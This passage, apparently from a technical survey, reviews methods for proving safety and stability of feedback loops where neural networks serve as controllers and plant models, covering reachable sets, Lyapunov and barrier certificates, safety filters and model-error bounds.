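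When g is a realistic network, the hard part is bounding it over a whole set of states, which DiffReach does with CROWN. DiffReach's Taylor models are mostly linear, with the form c + Az plus a remainder, where each component of z other than time runs from −1 to 1. For x between 0 and 1, this gives x = 0.5 + 0.5z. The controller in the one-number loop then gives u = −0.4 − 0.4z, so x + u = 0.1 + 0.1z, which lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the same z for x and u preserves the dependence between them. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically converted the Taylor model to a plain box before applying CROWN, and so lost this dependence at every control step.

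CROWN normally returns lower and upper bounds with different slopes, which do not fit the form c + Az plus an interval. DiffReach therefore requires both bounds to have the same slope, which makes them somewhat looser. One way to do this is to enclose every ReLU between parallel lines, which for the one-number loop on [−1, 1] means setting every α to 0.5. This gave [−1.05, 1.2], compared with [−0.4, 0.6] for free slopes.

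The controller's output u stays constant within each sampling period, so DiffReach treats u as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. It bounds the controller's output once at the start of the period, then advances the flowpipe through many shorter time steps. If the plant network predicts the next state directly, DiffReach skips the integration and applies CROWN once per step.

### Speed and excess

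Shen and Chou timed the next-state version on a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights, over ten steps from 128 starting sets. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a CROWN analysis that bounds all ten steps together. The joint analysis gave slightly tighter sets, as expected of symbolic propagation. Because the network was not trained to model a plant, the test measures speed but not the usefulness of the sets.

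The largest tests involve a group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables and a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables. Both plants appear to be modeled by equations rather than neural networks. Analyzing the six quadrotors over 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor, and the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated trajectories. The bounds for the arm were looser. The horizontal spread of its tip was 0.48 in simulation but 0.84 when computed with DiffReach, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed spread only to 0.74.

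The experiments on training and planning use two more plants. In the first, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The state has five variables, which give the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. Shen and Chou used data from a physics simulator to train a next-state network for planning, a neural ODE for the finer time scale and a controller network. This task joins two networks in a feedback loop. The second plant is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its controller is a network, but its plant model is a set of textbook equations. A separate small network, used only for planning, predicts the quadrotor's position from its current position and the commanded velocity.

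For the quadrotor, Shen and Chou measured how the excess grows as the horizon lengthens. The table gives the median volume of the computed sets divided by the volume found by dense sampling. They used a horizon of 1 to test the trained models.

| Horizon | Planning network | Equations with neural controller | Same, starting set in 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
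| 3 | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

The medians leave out every run whose computed set grew to infinite volume. For the equations with the neural controller, this happened in 42% of trajectories without splitting and 24% with it. The second column therefore covers only the easier cases, while the third also includes some harder ones that splitting kept finite. This may be why splitting sometimes seems to make the ratio worse.

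The table does not show that networks are easier to bound than equations, because the two loops differ in other ways. The planning network has three state variables and takes a planned list of commands, so it has no feedback. The other loop has twelve state variables and a controller. Volume ratios also multiply across variables. If the volumes cover the full state in each case, a ratio of 1.89 in three dimensions is an excess of about 24% per variable, and 18.62 in twelve dimensions is about 28%. The infinite sets are a more serious weakness than the excess volume, because a run that ends in one proves nothing.

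The pushing task, the only one with a neural ODE in a feedback loop, has no such table. So there are still few measurements of how the excess grows over long horizons when both the controller and the plant model are networks.

### Training a controller for a longer proof

An engineer who cannot tighten the bounds further can change the networks instead. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) approximated each plant with a ReLU network, kept that network fixed, and trained only the controller to be provably safe for as many steps as possible while still earning a high reward.

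Training directly for 50 steps would fail, because the bounds of an untrained loop are far too loose by then. Wu and colleagues instead lengthen the horizon one step at a time. In phase k they divide the starting set into a grid and compute, for each cell, a box around the states after k steps. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the training loss gains a penalty that grows with the overlap. If the unsafe states are those between a and b, for example, and the box runs from p to q, the penalty is

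max(q − a, 0) · max(b − p, 0),

which is zero exactly when the box misses the unsafe interval. Because the bounds are differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the controller to move or shrink the box. Fixing step k can break an earlier step, so the method also keeps a list of cells that came close to the unsafe states in earlier phases and includes them in the loss.

The memory needed for these gradients grows with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into stretches and use the box at the end of one stretch as the starting set for the next, so the gradient has to pass through only the last stretch. Propagation is symbolic within a stretch and concrete between stretches. This makes the bounds somewhat looser, but memory use no longer depends on the full horizon.

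Some starting states usually remain unproved. The method groups them by the constraint they might violate, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and trains a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a controller with a proof. When the system runs, it looks up the starting state and uses the matching controller throughout. Lane following needed one controller, and avoiding moving vehicles needed two. A quadrotor moving in a plane needed four controllers with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

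Wu and colleagues compared the result with five safe reinforcement learning methods. In the table, the number of verified steps is the longest horizon over which every starting state has a proof, and each baseline figure is the best of the five methods in that column.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best baseline | Reward | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
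| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, since none of the baselines trained for verifiability. A short verified horizon may mean that a baseline controller is unsafe, or only that its bounds are loose. In lane following, the five baselines were verified over all 80 steps for 88.5% to 99.8% of the starting set, so a small share of difficult states accounts for their horizons of seven or eight steps. The new method also earned much less reward there. The quadrotor results are more convincing. With fixed obstacles in the plane, the best baseline was verified over 50 steps for only 60.4% of the starting set. In the 12-variable task, the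 safest baseline violated a constraint in nearly 12% of sampled runs, while the new controllers had no violations in 10 million sampled starts, each run for 500 steps.

The method reached 15 steps on the largest task, which indicates how quickly its range shrinks as the plant becomes more complex. The sampled runs suggest that the controller stays safe far beyond that point, but they do not prove it.

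### Training the plant model to be easy to verify

Shen and Chou extend this kind of training to the plant model. They add a penalty on the size of the reachable set to the usual prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + λ · average of log(1 + V).

V sums the widths of the computed boxes over all steps and state variables, and λ weights the penalty. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon, while the starting sets shrink from a larger size to the intended one. Without this schedule, the sets can become so large early in training that their gradients are of little use.

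A training penalty that leads to smaller reachable sets is acceptable for a controller. The trained controller will run on the machine, so if it keeps the states closer together, the behavior of the real loop has changed. But applying the penalty to the plant model does not change the plant, so a smaller reachable set may mean only that the model has become smoother than the plant.

The effect appears even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the plant moves every state x in [0, 1] to 0.5x, and the model predicts ax, where a is trained. For states drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the mean squared error is (a − 0.5)²/3. The model's reachable set from [0, 1] after one step is [0, a], so the penalty is log(1 + a). With λ = 0.1, the total loss is smallest at a ≈ 0.39. A sound tool would prove that this model stays below 0.4 after one step, while the plant reaches 0.5. The mean squared error is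 only about 0.004, so a test score would hardly reveal the problem. Bounding the model error would reveal it, because the bound ε would have to be at least 0.11, and adding ε to the model's upper limit of 0.39 raises that limit to at least 0.5.

The penalty can also be harmless, because the computed boxes include states that the model cannot reach as well as states that it can. The one-number model contains ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z and has two ReLUs that may switch. ReLU(z + 2) − 2 also equals z for every z above −2, and its single ReLU never switches there. A model rewritten this way makes the same predictions on [−1, 1] and has tighter bounds. If training mainly finds changes like this, the proof becomes easier and the model stays as accurate.

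The published measurements cannot fully separate the two effects. Shen and Chou report that the penalty made predictions only slightly worse and the computed sets much smaller. To check the sets against the plant, they took 1,000 random starting sets, ran 64 sampled states from each through the true dynamics, and measured the volume of the box around the results. The volumes of the computed sets were much closer to these when the models were trained with the penalty.

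This comparison of sizes is some evidence against severe flattening, but a computed set of the right volume can still lie in the wrong place and miss states that the plant reaches. Shen and Chou show examples in which the plant's states and the computed sets overlap closely, but they do not report how often a sampled trajectory left its set. They could have calculated that rate from the same 64 trajectories. It would be a more direct test, although even a rate of zero would not bound the model's error.

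The danger is probably greatest in tasks like block pushing. The block does not move until the pusher touches it, so two nearly identical pusher positions can lead to different outcomes. A model that spreads this change over a wider range of positions will have smaller reachable sets, but it will be wrong close to contact, where accuracy matters most for planning. Shen and Chou acknowledge that their method still has difficulty with contact dynamics.

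Shen and Chou's planning experiments test the trained models less directly. The planner samples many sequences of actions, computes the reachable set of each, and gives a sequence a worse score if its set touches an obstacle or grows too large. It then improves the best candidate by gradient descent. Shen and Chou compared this planner with an ordinary one that ignores reachable sets, using models trained with the penalty for both. They also tested the ordinary planner with models trained without the penalty. With small or no disturbances, all three setups succeeded about equally often. With large disturbances, the planner that used reachable sets did best, and the ordinary planner with models trained without the penalty deteriorated badly, especially on the quadrotor.

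So the penalty left the models usable for control and may have improved them. But the planner weighs a collision in the reachable set against other objectives, so it can still choose a plan whose set touches an obstacle. It also replans from the current state every few steps, which corrects prediction errors before they accumulate. A robot can therefore succeed at its task even if the plant's states would leave the model's reachable sets over a longer horizon.

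## Proofs of stability and safety without a time limit

A reachable-set proof covers only a fixed number of steps. For example, if the model loop is x' = 1.01x, with starting states in [−0.5, 0.5] and unsafe states above 1, a verifier can prove safety for 50 steps because no state exceeds 0.83 by then. But some states become unsafe at step 70. The (k, l) induction of Dutta and colleagues gives proofs with no time limit, but only if one computed set fits inside an earlier one. Loose bounds can prevent this even in a stable loop.

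A certificate function assigns a number to each state. The analyst proves that one step of the loop changes this number in the right direction from every state in a region. If the state also stays in the region, the result holds for every later step.

### Conditions on a single step

For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. Let x* be the state where the loop should settle, and let S be the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. The conditions on the composed map are

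V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(F̂(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with κ between 0 and 1.

Under the third condition, V never rises, so the next state is also in S and the condition applies again. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value. If V is continuous and S is bounded, the state therefore tends to x*, and S is part of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the loop converges to x*. In the one-number loop, V(x) = |x| meets the conditions with κ = 0.5, since each step at least halves the distance from 0.

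For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(F̂(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

A loop that meets these conditions never reaches an unsafe state, but it may never settle. If the one-number loop starts in [−1, 1] and the states above 1.2 are unsafe, B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies them. The same B also works for the shifted loop F̂ + 0.1, even though that loop settles at 0.2 and |x| is no longer a Lyapunov function for it.

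Engineers often train V or B as a network too, in addition to the controller and the plant model. Computing V(F̂(x)) uses all three networks, and the condition compares the result with a second copy of V. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the Lyapunov condition for the one-number loop contains nine ReLUs, five in the loop and two in each copy of V, compared with 50 in ten steps of the loop. But the condition has to hold over all of S, where more ReLUs can switch than on a small starting set, and someone has to find V first. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding stability is in general NP-hard even when the loop contains a single neuron. Practical methods therefore look for sufficient conditions for stability, which a stable loop can fail.

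### Sector conditions and NLq theory

Proofs of this kind for loops in which both the plant model and the controller are neural networks go back to the 1990s. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, derived stability conditions for what they called NLq systems, in which linear and nonlinear operations alternate over q layers. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996), in *NLq Theory*, built a control framework for such loops on this form. Connecting the two networks gives another system of this form, so the same conditions apply to the loop.

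The nonlinear operations have to satisfy a sector condition, which confines their graphs between two straight lines. For tanh and ReLU, the output is always s · z, where z is the input and s is some number from 0 to 1. Take the plant model x' = 0.4 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(u) with the controller u = −0.6 tanh(x). Replacing each tanh with an unknown slope gives

x' = (0.4s₁ − 0.3s₂s₃)x.

The factor in brackets lies between −0.3 and 0.4 whatever the slopes are, so |x| shrinks to at most 40% of its size at each step and the loop converges from every state. With many state variables, the analyst compares matrices instead of numbers. *NLq theory* (Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor, 1997) lists three types of sufficient condition. The first, diagonal scaling, rescales the variables to make the comparison less strict.

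The method needs no search over ReLU settings, but it can fail on very simple loops. In the one-number loop, it allows x' to be anywhere from −1.2x to 2.3x, although the true factor is 0.5 or 0.2. This happens because the sector condition lets the slopes of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both equal 1, although the two are never active together. Detailleur and colleagues avoid this by describing y = ReLU(z) exactly, with the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, but their plants are polynomial equations and only the controller is a network. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) keeps the sector conditions and uses them to estimate a region of attraction for linear plants with bounded perturbations.

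Some recent work does use a neural network in the plant model. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), the plant is a recurrent network with weight matrix W, and the controller is linear, u = Kx. The closed loop is then also a recurrent network, with weight matrix W + BK, where B describes how the input enters. Solving a matrix inequality gives a K for which all trajectories approach one another. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) treats a plant with four state variables and two inputs, where ReLU networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons model only the effect of the inputs.

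### Training the controller and the certificate together

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) kept a trained plant network fixed and trained a controller network together with a Lyapunov network. All three networks use leaky ReLUs, so a mixed-integer program can encode the Lyapunov conditions exactly.

A trained plant network rarely predicts that the plant stays exactly at rest. If the loop moves away from x* at all, no Lyapunov function exists, because V(F̂(x*)) would have to be both positive and zero. Dai and colleagues therefore define the plant model as

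f̂(x, u) = φ(x, u) − φ(x*, u*) + x*,

where φ is a network and u* is the input that holds the plant at x*, such as the thrust for hovering. Substituting x* and u* gives exactly x*. They correct the controller in the same way, so that it returns u* at x*, and clip its output to the limits of the motors.

The certificate has the form

V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where φ_V is a network, |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values, and the matrix R makes the last term positive everywhere except at x*. Without that term V would probably be linear around x*, and a linear function that is zero at x* is negative on one side of it.

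Two mixed-integer programs, one for each condition (V > 0 and the decrease of V), then find the worst violation in a box around x*. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold throughout the box. Otherwise the solver has found a counterexample, and Dai and colleagues tried two ways of using it. The first adds the counterexamples to a training set, adjusts the controller and V by gradient descent until the violations on that set disappear or training reaches a limit, and runs the solver again. The second reduces the worst violation directly, without a training set. It fixes the solver's binary variables at their optimal values, which leaves a linear system, and differentiates the solution with respect to the networks' weights.

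| Plant | State variables | Hidden neurons (plant, controller, V) | Training on counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10, 4, 16 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 14, 10, 24 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 20, 24, 36 | stopped after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

These are average times for fairly small boxes, and the first method's average for the planar quadrotor leaves out two runs that timed out after six hours. Larger boxes took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. The networks are tiny, and the decrease condition for the full quadrotor has 116 hidden neurons, counting V twice. Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method fails on the full quadrotor because a limited number of counterexamples cannot cover a 12-dimensional space, so training fixes the known violations and creates others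 elsewhere.

Checking the conditions on a box doesn't make the whole box a region of attraction. Suppose x' = −0.5x, V(x) = |x| and the box is [−0.1, 1]. V falls at every step, but from x = 1 the loop goes to −0.5, outside the box. Dai and colleagues therefore compute the smallest value of V on the edge of the box, which is 0.1 here, and claim only the states with V at or below it. But a loop that moves in discrete steps can jump over the edge. If V is also that low somewhere outside the box, the state can land there, where the conditions are unchecked. Proving that every claimed state has its successor in the box would rule this out.

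Dai and colleagues trained the plant networks on simulated data, so they could also test their controllers on the original equations. The neural controller brought the planar quadrotor to the target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starts, and a standard linear controller did so from 8,078. The full quadrotor also reached the target in simulation, but V sometimes rose along the way. The certificate rules out such rises for the model F̂, but it does not hold for the original equations. The full quadrotor's plant network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the others, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver.

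A proof for the plant would need V to fall by a margin that covers the model error, but V can fall only slightly close to x*. *Identification For Control Based on Neural Networks* (2024) proves convergence only to an ellipsoid around the target when the model error is at most ε. The ellipsoid's radius is proportional to ε.

### Replacing the solver with bound propagation

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) keeps the mixed-integer check but uses faster, approximate gradient-based checks during training. Bound propagation can replace the mixed-integer solver. Li and colleagues write V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) as one computation graph, in which f can be a set of equations or a learned network. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that this expression is positive throughout a box. Switching from a Lyapunov condition to a barrier condition takes only a few lines of code. The tutorial's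 example of a learned model is small, with one state variable and two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

Bounds that are even slightly loose cannot prove the decrease condition at x*, where both sides are zero. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. In their example, κ is 0.1 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, so they prove V(F̂(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ (the tolerance divided by κ), but not that it reaches zero. Dai and colleagues stop once violations are of the same order, so their certificates have a similar limit in practice.

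Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified larger barrier networks than SMT-based methods could handle. The barrier is the only network in their problem, since the plant is given by known differential equations. Because time is continuous, the barrier condition involves the slope of B in the direction of motion, so they have to bound the network's gradient as well as its value, and then the product of that gradient with the plant equations. A neural ODE plant would require the same extra work, but a next-state plant network would not, because the verifier only has to evaluate B before and after the step.

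If the plant model includes random noise, a barrier usually guarantees safety only with some probability. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) treats plants that are noisy neural networks. It finds a barrier by convex optimisation, derives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, and adjusts the control input as little as possible if that bound is too low. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen and Laurenti, 2022) trains a neural network as the barrier and certifies it by bound propagation.

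Such guarantees commonly weaken with time. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states and starts at 0.01, and its expected value rises by at most 0.0005 per step. A standard inequality then limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps to 6%. Over 2,000 steps, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

### Choosing a safe input at every step

A safety filter moves part of the proof to run time, with no fixed controller to verify. At each step, the filter looks for an input that keeps the next state safe according to the plant network and brings it as close as possible to a desired state. The current state is known, so the filter searches only over inputs.

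In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu describe safety with an index φ that is at most 0 in safe states (φ here is a function of the state, not a network). The input u must satisfy

φ(f̂(x, u)) ≤ max(0, φ(x) − γΔt),

where Δt is the time step and γ a chosen rate. From a state with φ at or below 0, the model's next state also has φ at or below 0. From a state above 0, φ falls by at least γΔt per step until it gets there. A mixed-integer program encodes the plant network and finds the best input that meets the condition. Since φ can be curved, the program uses a linear approximation of it, and a constant added to φ covers the resulting error.

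The guarantee fails if no input meets the condition, which easily happens when φ measures only distance. The vehicle in the experiments can reach a speed of 2 and brake at a rate of up to 4, so it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. If it drives straight at an obstacle at full speed with only 0.3 to spare, it is still safe by that measure, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Wei and Liu therefore use an index that also depends on how fast the distance is changing:

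φ(x) = d_min^a − d^a − b · (rate of change of d) + c,

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. A vehicle that approaches quickly gets a high index while it is still far away, so the filter brakes early. An evolutionary search chooses a, b and c to minimise the share of sampled states that have no admissible input.

On 100 collision-avoidance tasks, the distance-only index never succeeded, partly because the starting states were difficult. A hand-tuned index succeeded in 89 tasks, and in the other 11 the system reached states with no admissible input. The learned index succeeded in all 100. On 100 tasks of following a moving target, the distance-only index succeeded in 43, the hand-tuned index in 82 and the learned index in all 100.

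Wei and Liu also prove a result that extends feasibility from samples to all states. If every state lies within a distance δ of a sample, and each sample has an input that meets the condition with a margin of

k_φ(1 + k_f Δt)δ,

then every state has an admissible input. Here k_φ and k_f are Lipschitz constants of the index and the plant network. The experiment tested 40,000 states, which is only about 14 values for each of the four state variables, and Wei and Liu do not report checking the margin. The absence of infeasible samples is therefore good evidence that a safe input always exists in these tasks, but it is not a proof. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

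Solving time is the other difficulty. One decision took 0.36 seconds with a plant network of three layers of 50 neurons and 1.2 seconds with four such layers. With four layers of 100 neurons, a decision took longer than the two-second limit that Wei and Liu set for real-time use.

*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) speeds up the filter by removing the binary variables. It lets each ReLU's output lie anywhere between the exact function and an upper limit, which is a straight line in one version and a quadratic curve in the other. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the straight line allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The optimiser can therefore choose a control input that appears safe only because the relaxed model allows a next state the network would never produce. In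 one of the paper's tests, the relaxed model with the ordinary index led to a collision.

The safety condition must therefore hold for every next state that the relaxation allows. This requires a stricter index, which took 19.4 hours to compute in advance instead of 4.57. Fewer inputs also count as safe, because an input that is safe for the plant network may not be safe for the whole relaxed range. The table gives the mean time per decision for collision avoidance with a linear objective.

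| Plant network | Mixed-integer program | Straight-line limit | Quadratic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | 0.058 s | 0.003 s | 0.030 s |
| 3 layers of 100 | 0.255 s | 0.008 s | 0.716 s |
| 4 layers of 100 | 151 s | 0.028 s | 2.76 s |

Hu and colleagues summarise their method as 10 to 100 times faster, but the straight-line version was about 7 to 5,400 times faster across both tasks and both objectives, with the largest gains on the deepest network. The quadratic version tracked the desired states more closely, but on the three-layer network it was slower than the mixed-integer program in every comparison.

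The claim of guaranteed safety needs some qualification because the condition requires an upper bound on the index over the relaxed range, and the experiments estimate that bound by sampling, which can miss the worst case. The solver for the quadratic version also finds only local optima, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this risks unsoundness.

A filter must output something even when no input meets the condition. Wei and Liu relax the constraint in that case, so the guarantee no longer holds when the system is closest to danger. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for controllers that plan several steps ahead. The guarantees from both filters hold only if the plant matches its network. If it doesn't, an input that passes the check can lead to an unsafe state or to one from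 which no safe input exists.

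## Adding a bound on the model's error to the proof

The proofs in the last three sections concern the model loop F̂, and the plant may behave differently. An engineer who has a valid model error bound ε on a validity domain D can adapt the proofs with only modest changes, by treating the model's error as an unknown disturbance of limited size.

### The error as a disturbance

Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be a trajectory of the real loop, and let d_k be the difference between the plant's next state and the model's prediction from the same state:

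d_k = f(x_k, π(x_k)) − f̂(x_k, π(x_k)).

Rearranging gives x_{k+1} = F̂(x_k) + d_k, with no approximation. If the pair (x_k, π(x_k)) lies in D, then d_k is at most ε in size. Every true trajectory that stays in D is therefore also a trajectory of

x' = F̂(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to transfer results about a network to the system it approximates. The argument works for networks that output rates of change as well as those that output next states, so it also covers neural ODEs.

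The bound on d_k holds only while the trajectory stays in D, and proving that it stays there requires the bound. Induction avoids this circularity. Let X₀ be the starting set, and let X_{k+1} contain every state F̂(x) + d with x in X_k and ‖d‖ ≤ ε. The initial state x_0 lies in X₀ by definition. If x_k lies in X_k, and every state in X_k paired with its input lies in D, then ‖d_k‖ ≤ ε and x_{k+1} lies in X_{k+1}. The analyst therefore only has to check the computed sets against D, and doesn't need to know the plant's actual trajectory. If a check fails, the later sets are not guaranteed to contain the plant's state unless some other mechanism keeps the loop in D.

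The disturbed system allows trajectories that the plant can't follow. If the plant follows x' = f(x, u), the model's error is the same every time the plant returns to a given state and input, but d may take a new value at each step. The extra trajectories can make a proof fail even when the property holds for the plant, but a proof that succeeds is still sound.

### Enlarging the reachable sets

The only new operation in a reachability computation is to enlarge each set by ε in every direction before computing the next. For the one-number loop, let ε be 0.05, let the initial set be [0, 1], and let D contain the states from −0.1 to 1 with the inputs the controller gives there.

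| Step | Set predicted by F̂ | Set after enlarging by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.05, 0.55] |
| 2 | [−0.01, 0.275] | [−0.06, 0.325] |
| 3 | [−0.012, 0.1625] | [−0.062, 0.2125] |

All these sets lie within D, so they contain the plant's states as well as the model's. Later sets approach [−0.0625, 0.1] instead of shrinking to 0. The earlier proof that the loop avoids all states above 0.55 after one step still holds, but with no margin.

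The disturbance adds little to the solver's problem directly. A mixed-integer program needs one more continuous variable, between −ε and ε, for each state variable at each step, and no new binary variables. But the wider sets can make the networks harder to analyse. None of the loop's five ReLUs can switch in the first step, which starts from [0, 1], but all five can switch in the second because the enlarged set [−0.05, 0.55] contains 0.

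*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) also builds closed-loop reachable sets by adding disturbance sets step by step, and its method accepts neural network dynamics. But these disturbance sets cover the error from linearising the model, so an analyst would have to add a separate allowance for the difference between the model and the plant.

### How errors accumulate

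A Lipschitz constant gives a quick estimate of how far the plant can drift from a simulation of the model. Start both loops from the same state, and let e_k be the distance between them after k steps. If F̂ has Lipschitz constant L on a set that contains both trajectories, then

e_{k+1} ≤ L e_k + ε.

The first term is the old difference after one more step of the model, and the second is the new error. Since e₀ = 0, the distance is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series for k steps gives

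e_k ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or kε if L is exactly 1. When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). For ε = 0.05 and L = 0.5, it therefore stays below 0.1 however long the loop runs. With L = 1.5, the same ε allows a difference of about 5.67 after ten steps.

L should be the constant of the closed loop, because feedback corrects part of each error. Suppose an error leaves the plant in the one-number loop 0.05 above a positive predicted state. If the input stayed the same, this difference would grow to 0.065 at the next step, because the model alone multiplies positive differences by 1.3. But the controller measures the higher state and lowers its input by 0.04, which leaves a difference of 0.025. Using the model's own constant of 1.3 gives a bound of 2.13 after ten steps. Combining separate constants for the two networks gives an even looser bound. The model's constants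 are 1.3 for the state and 1 for the input, and the controller's is 0.8, so the combined constant is 1.3 + 1 · 0.8 = 2.1 and the bound is about 76. Like interval arithmetic, this calculation does not account for the input counteracting the state.

The same formula has a continuous-time counterpart. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) enlarges an interval by a radius that grows with time. If the growth rate c is constant, the radius is proportional to (e^{ct} − 1)/c, which levels off when c is negative.

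### Contraction analysis

A stable loop can still have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Take

x₁' = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂

x₂' = 0.5x₂,

which converges to 0 from every state. If the distance between two states is the larger of their differences in x₁ and x₂, L is 2.5 and the error bound explodes. If differences in x₂ count eight times as much, L falls to 0.75. An error of 0.05 in each variable now counts as 0.4, so the accumulated distance stays below 0.4/(1 − 0.75) = 1.6. That keeps the error in x₁ below 1.6 and the error in x₂ below 0.2.

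Contraction analysis looks for a measure of distance in which all trajectories approach one another, and the measure may vary from state to state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, train a neural plant model and then a second network that supplies this measure. In one of their three tasks, the controller is also a network. If the model were perfect, the distance between the plant and its planned trajectory would shrink at rate λ. With a model error of at most ε, the plant instead stays in a tube around the plan. If the plant starts on the plan, their inequality implies that the tube's radius is at most cε/λ, where c accounts for converting between the learned distance and the ordinary one.

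Chou and colleagues also let the error bound increase with distance from the training data. If the plant strays from the plan, the model error may then grow and push the plant further away. This reduces the effective contraction rate to λ − cK, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the model error. For a simulated rope with 22 state variables, the published constants imply a reduction from 0.0625 to about 0.02. For a planar quadrotor, the feedback can also move the inputs away from the data, and the rate falls from 0.09 to about −0.06. With a negative rate, the guaranteed tube can keep widening, so the tube is useful only for plans of limited duration.

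In simulation, the plant never left its tube in 50 trials with a car, 65 with a quadrotor and 10 with a rope. Chou and colleagues compared this with a planner that assumed the largest training error everywhere in the trusted domain. That planner failed to find a plan in 19 of the 50 car tasks and all of the quadrotor tasks. With the same planner, the plant left the tube in 6 of the 10 rope trials, because the error between training points can exceed the largest error at them. A single ε can therefore be too large to be useful in some places and too small to be valid in others. The successful trials are not a proof, and the guarantees hold only with a stated probability because Chou and colleagues estimate the error bound and check the contraction condition from samples.

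### Staying bounded under a persistent disturbance

An invariant set, which the state cannot leave once inside, bounds the state for all time. Wang, Weng and Daniel look for such a set in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. Their controller is a neural network, but their plant model is linear. The loop has two unknown inputs, the model's error and a false sensor reading that may continue indefinitely.

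The method looks for limits on the measurements, the inputs and the model error that meet three conditions. First, bound propagation must confirm that measurements within their assumed limit produce inputs within theirs. Second, the states and inputs must keep the model error within its limit. Third, the plant's response to all of these and the false readings must keep the measurements within their assumed limit. If all three conditions hold, induction shows that a loop starting from rest never exceeds any of the limits.

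The algorithm finds these limits by starting from zero and recalculating until they stop growing. For the one-number loop with ε = 0.05, the limit on |x| would rise to 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.0875, approaching 0.1. The algorithm enlarges each limit by one part in a million before testing it, so it would finish here after about 20 rounds instead of approaching 0.1 for ever.

The plant in the experiments, a pole balanced on a cart, is unstable, so the effect of a disturbance on the plant alone would grow without limit. Wang and colleagues therefore add a step in which they split the controller into a linear part and a remainder, and combine the linear part with the plant model. The method can proceed if this combination is stable. As with the Lipschitz constant, the calculation needs to include the feedback to be useful.

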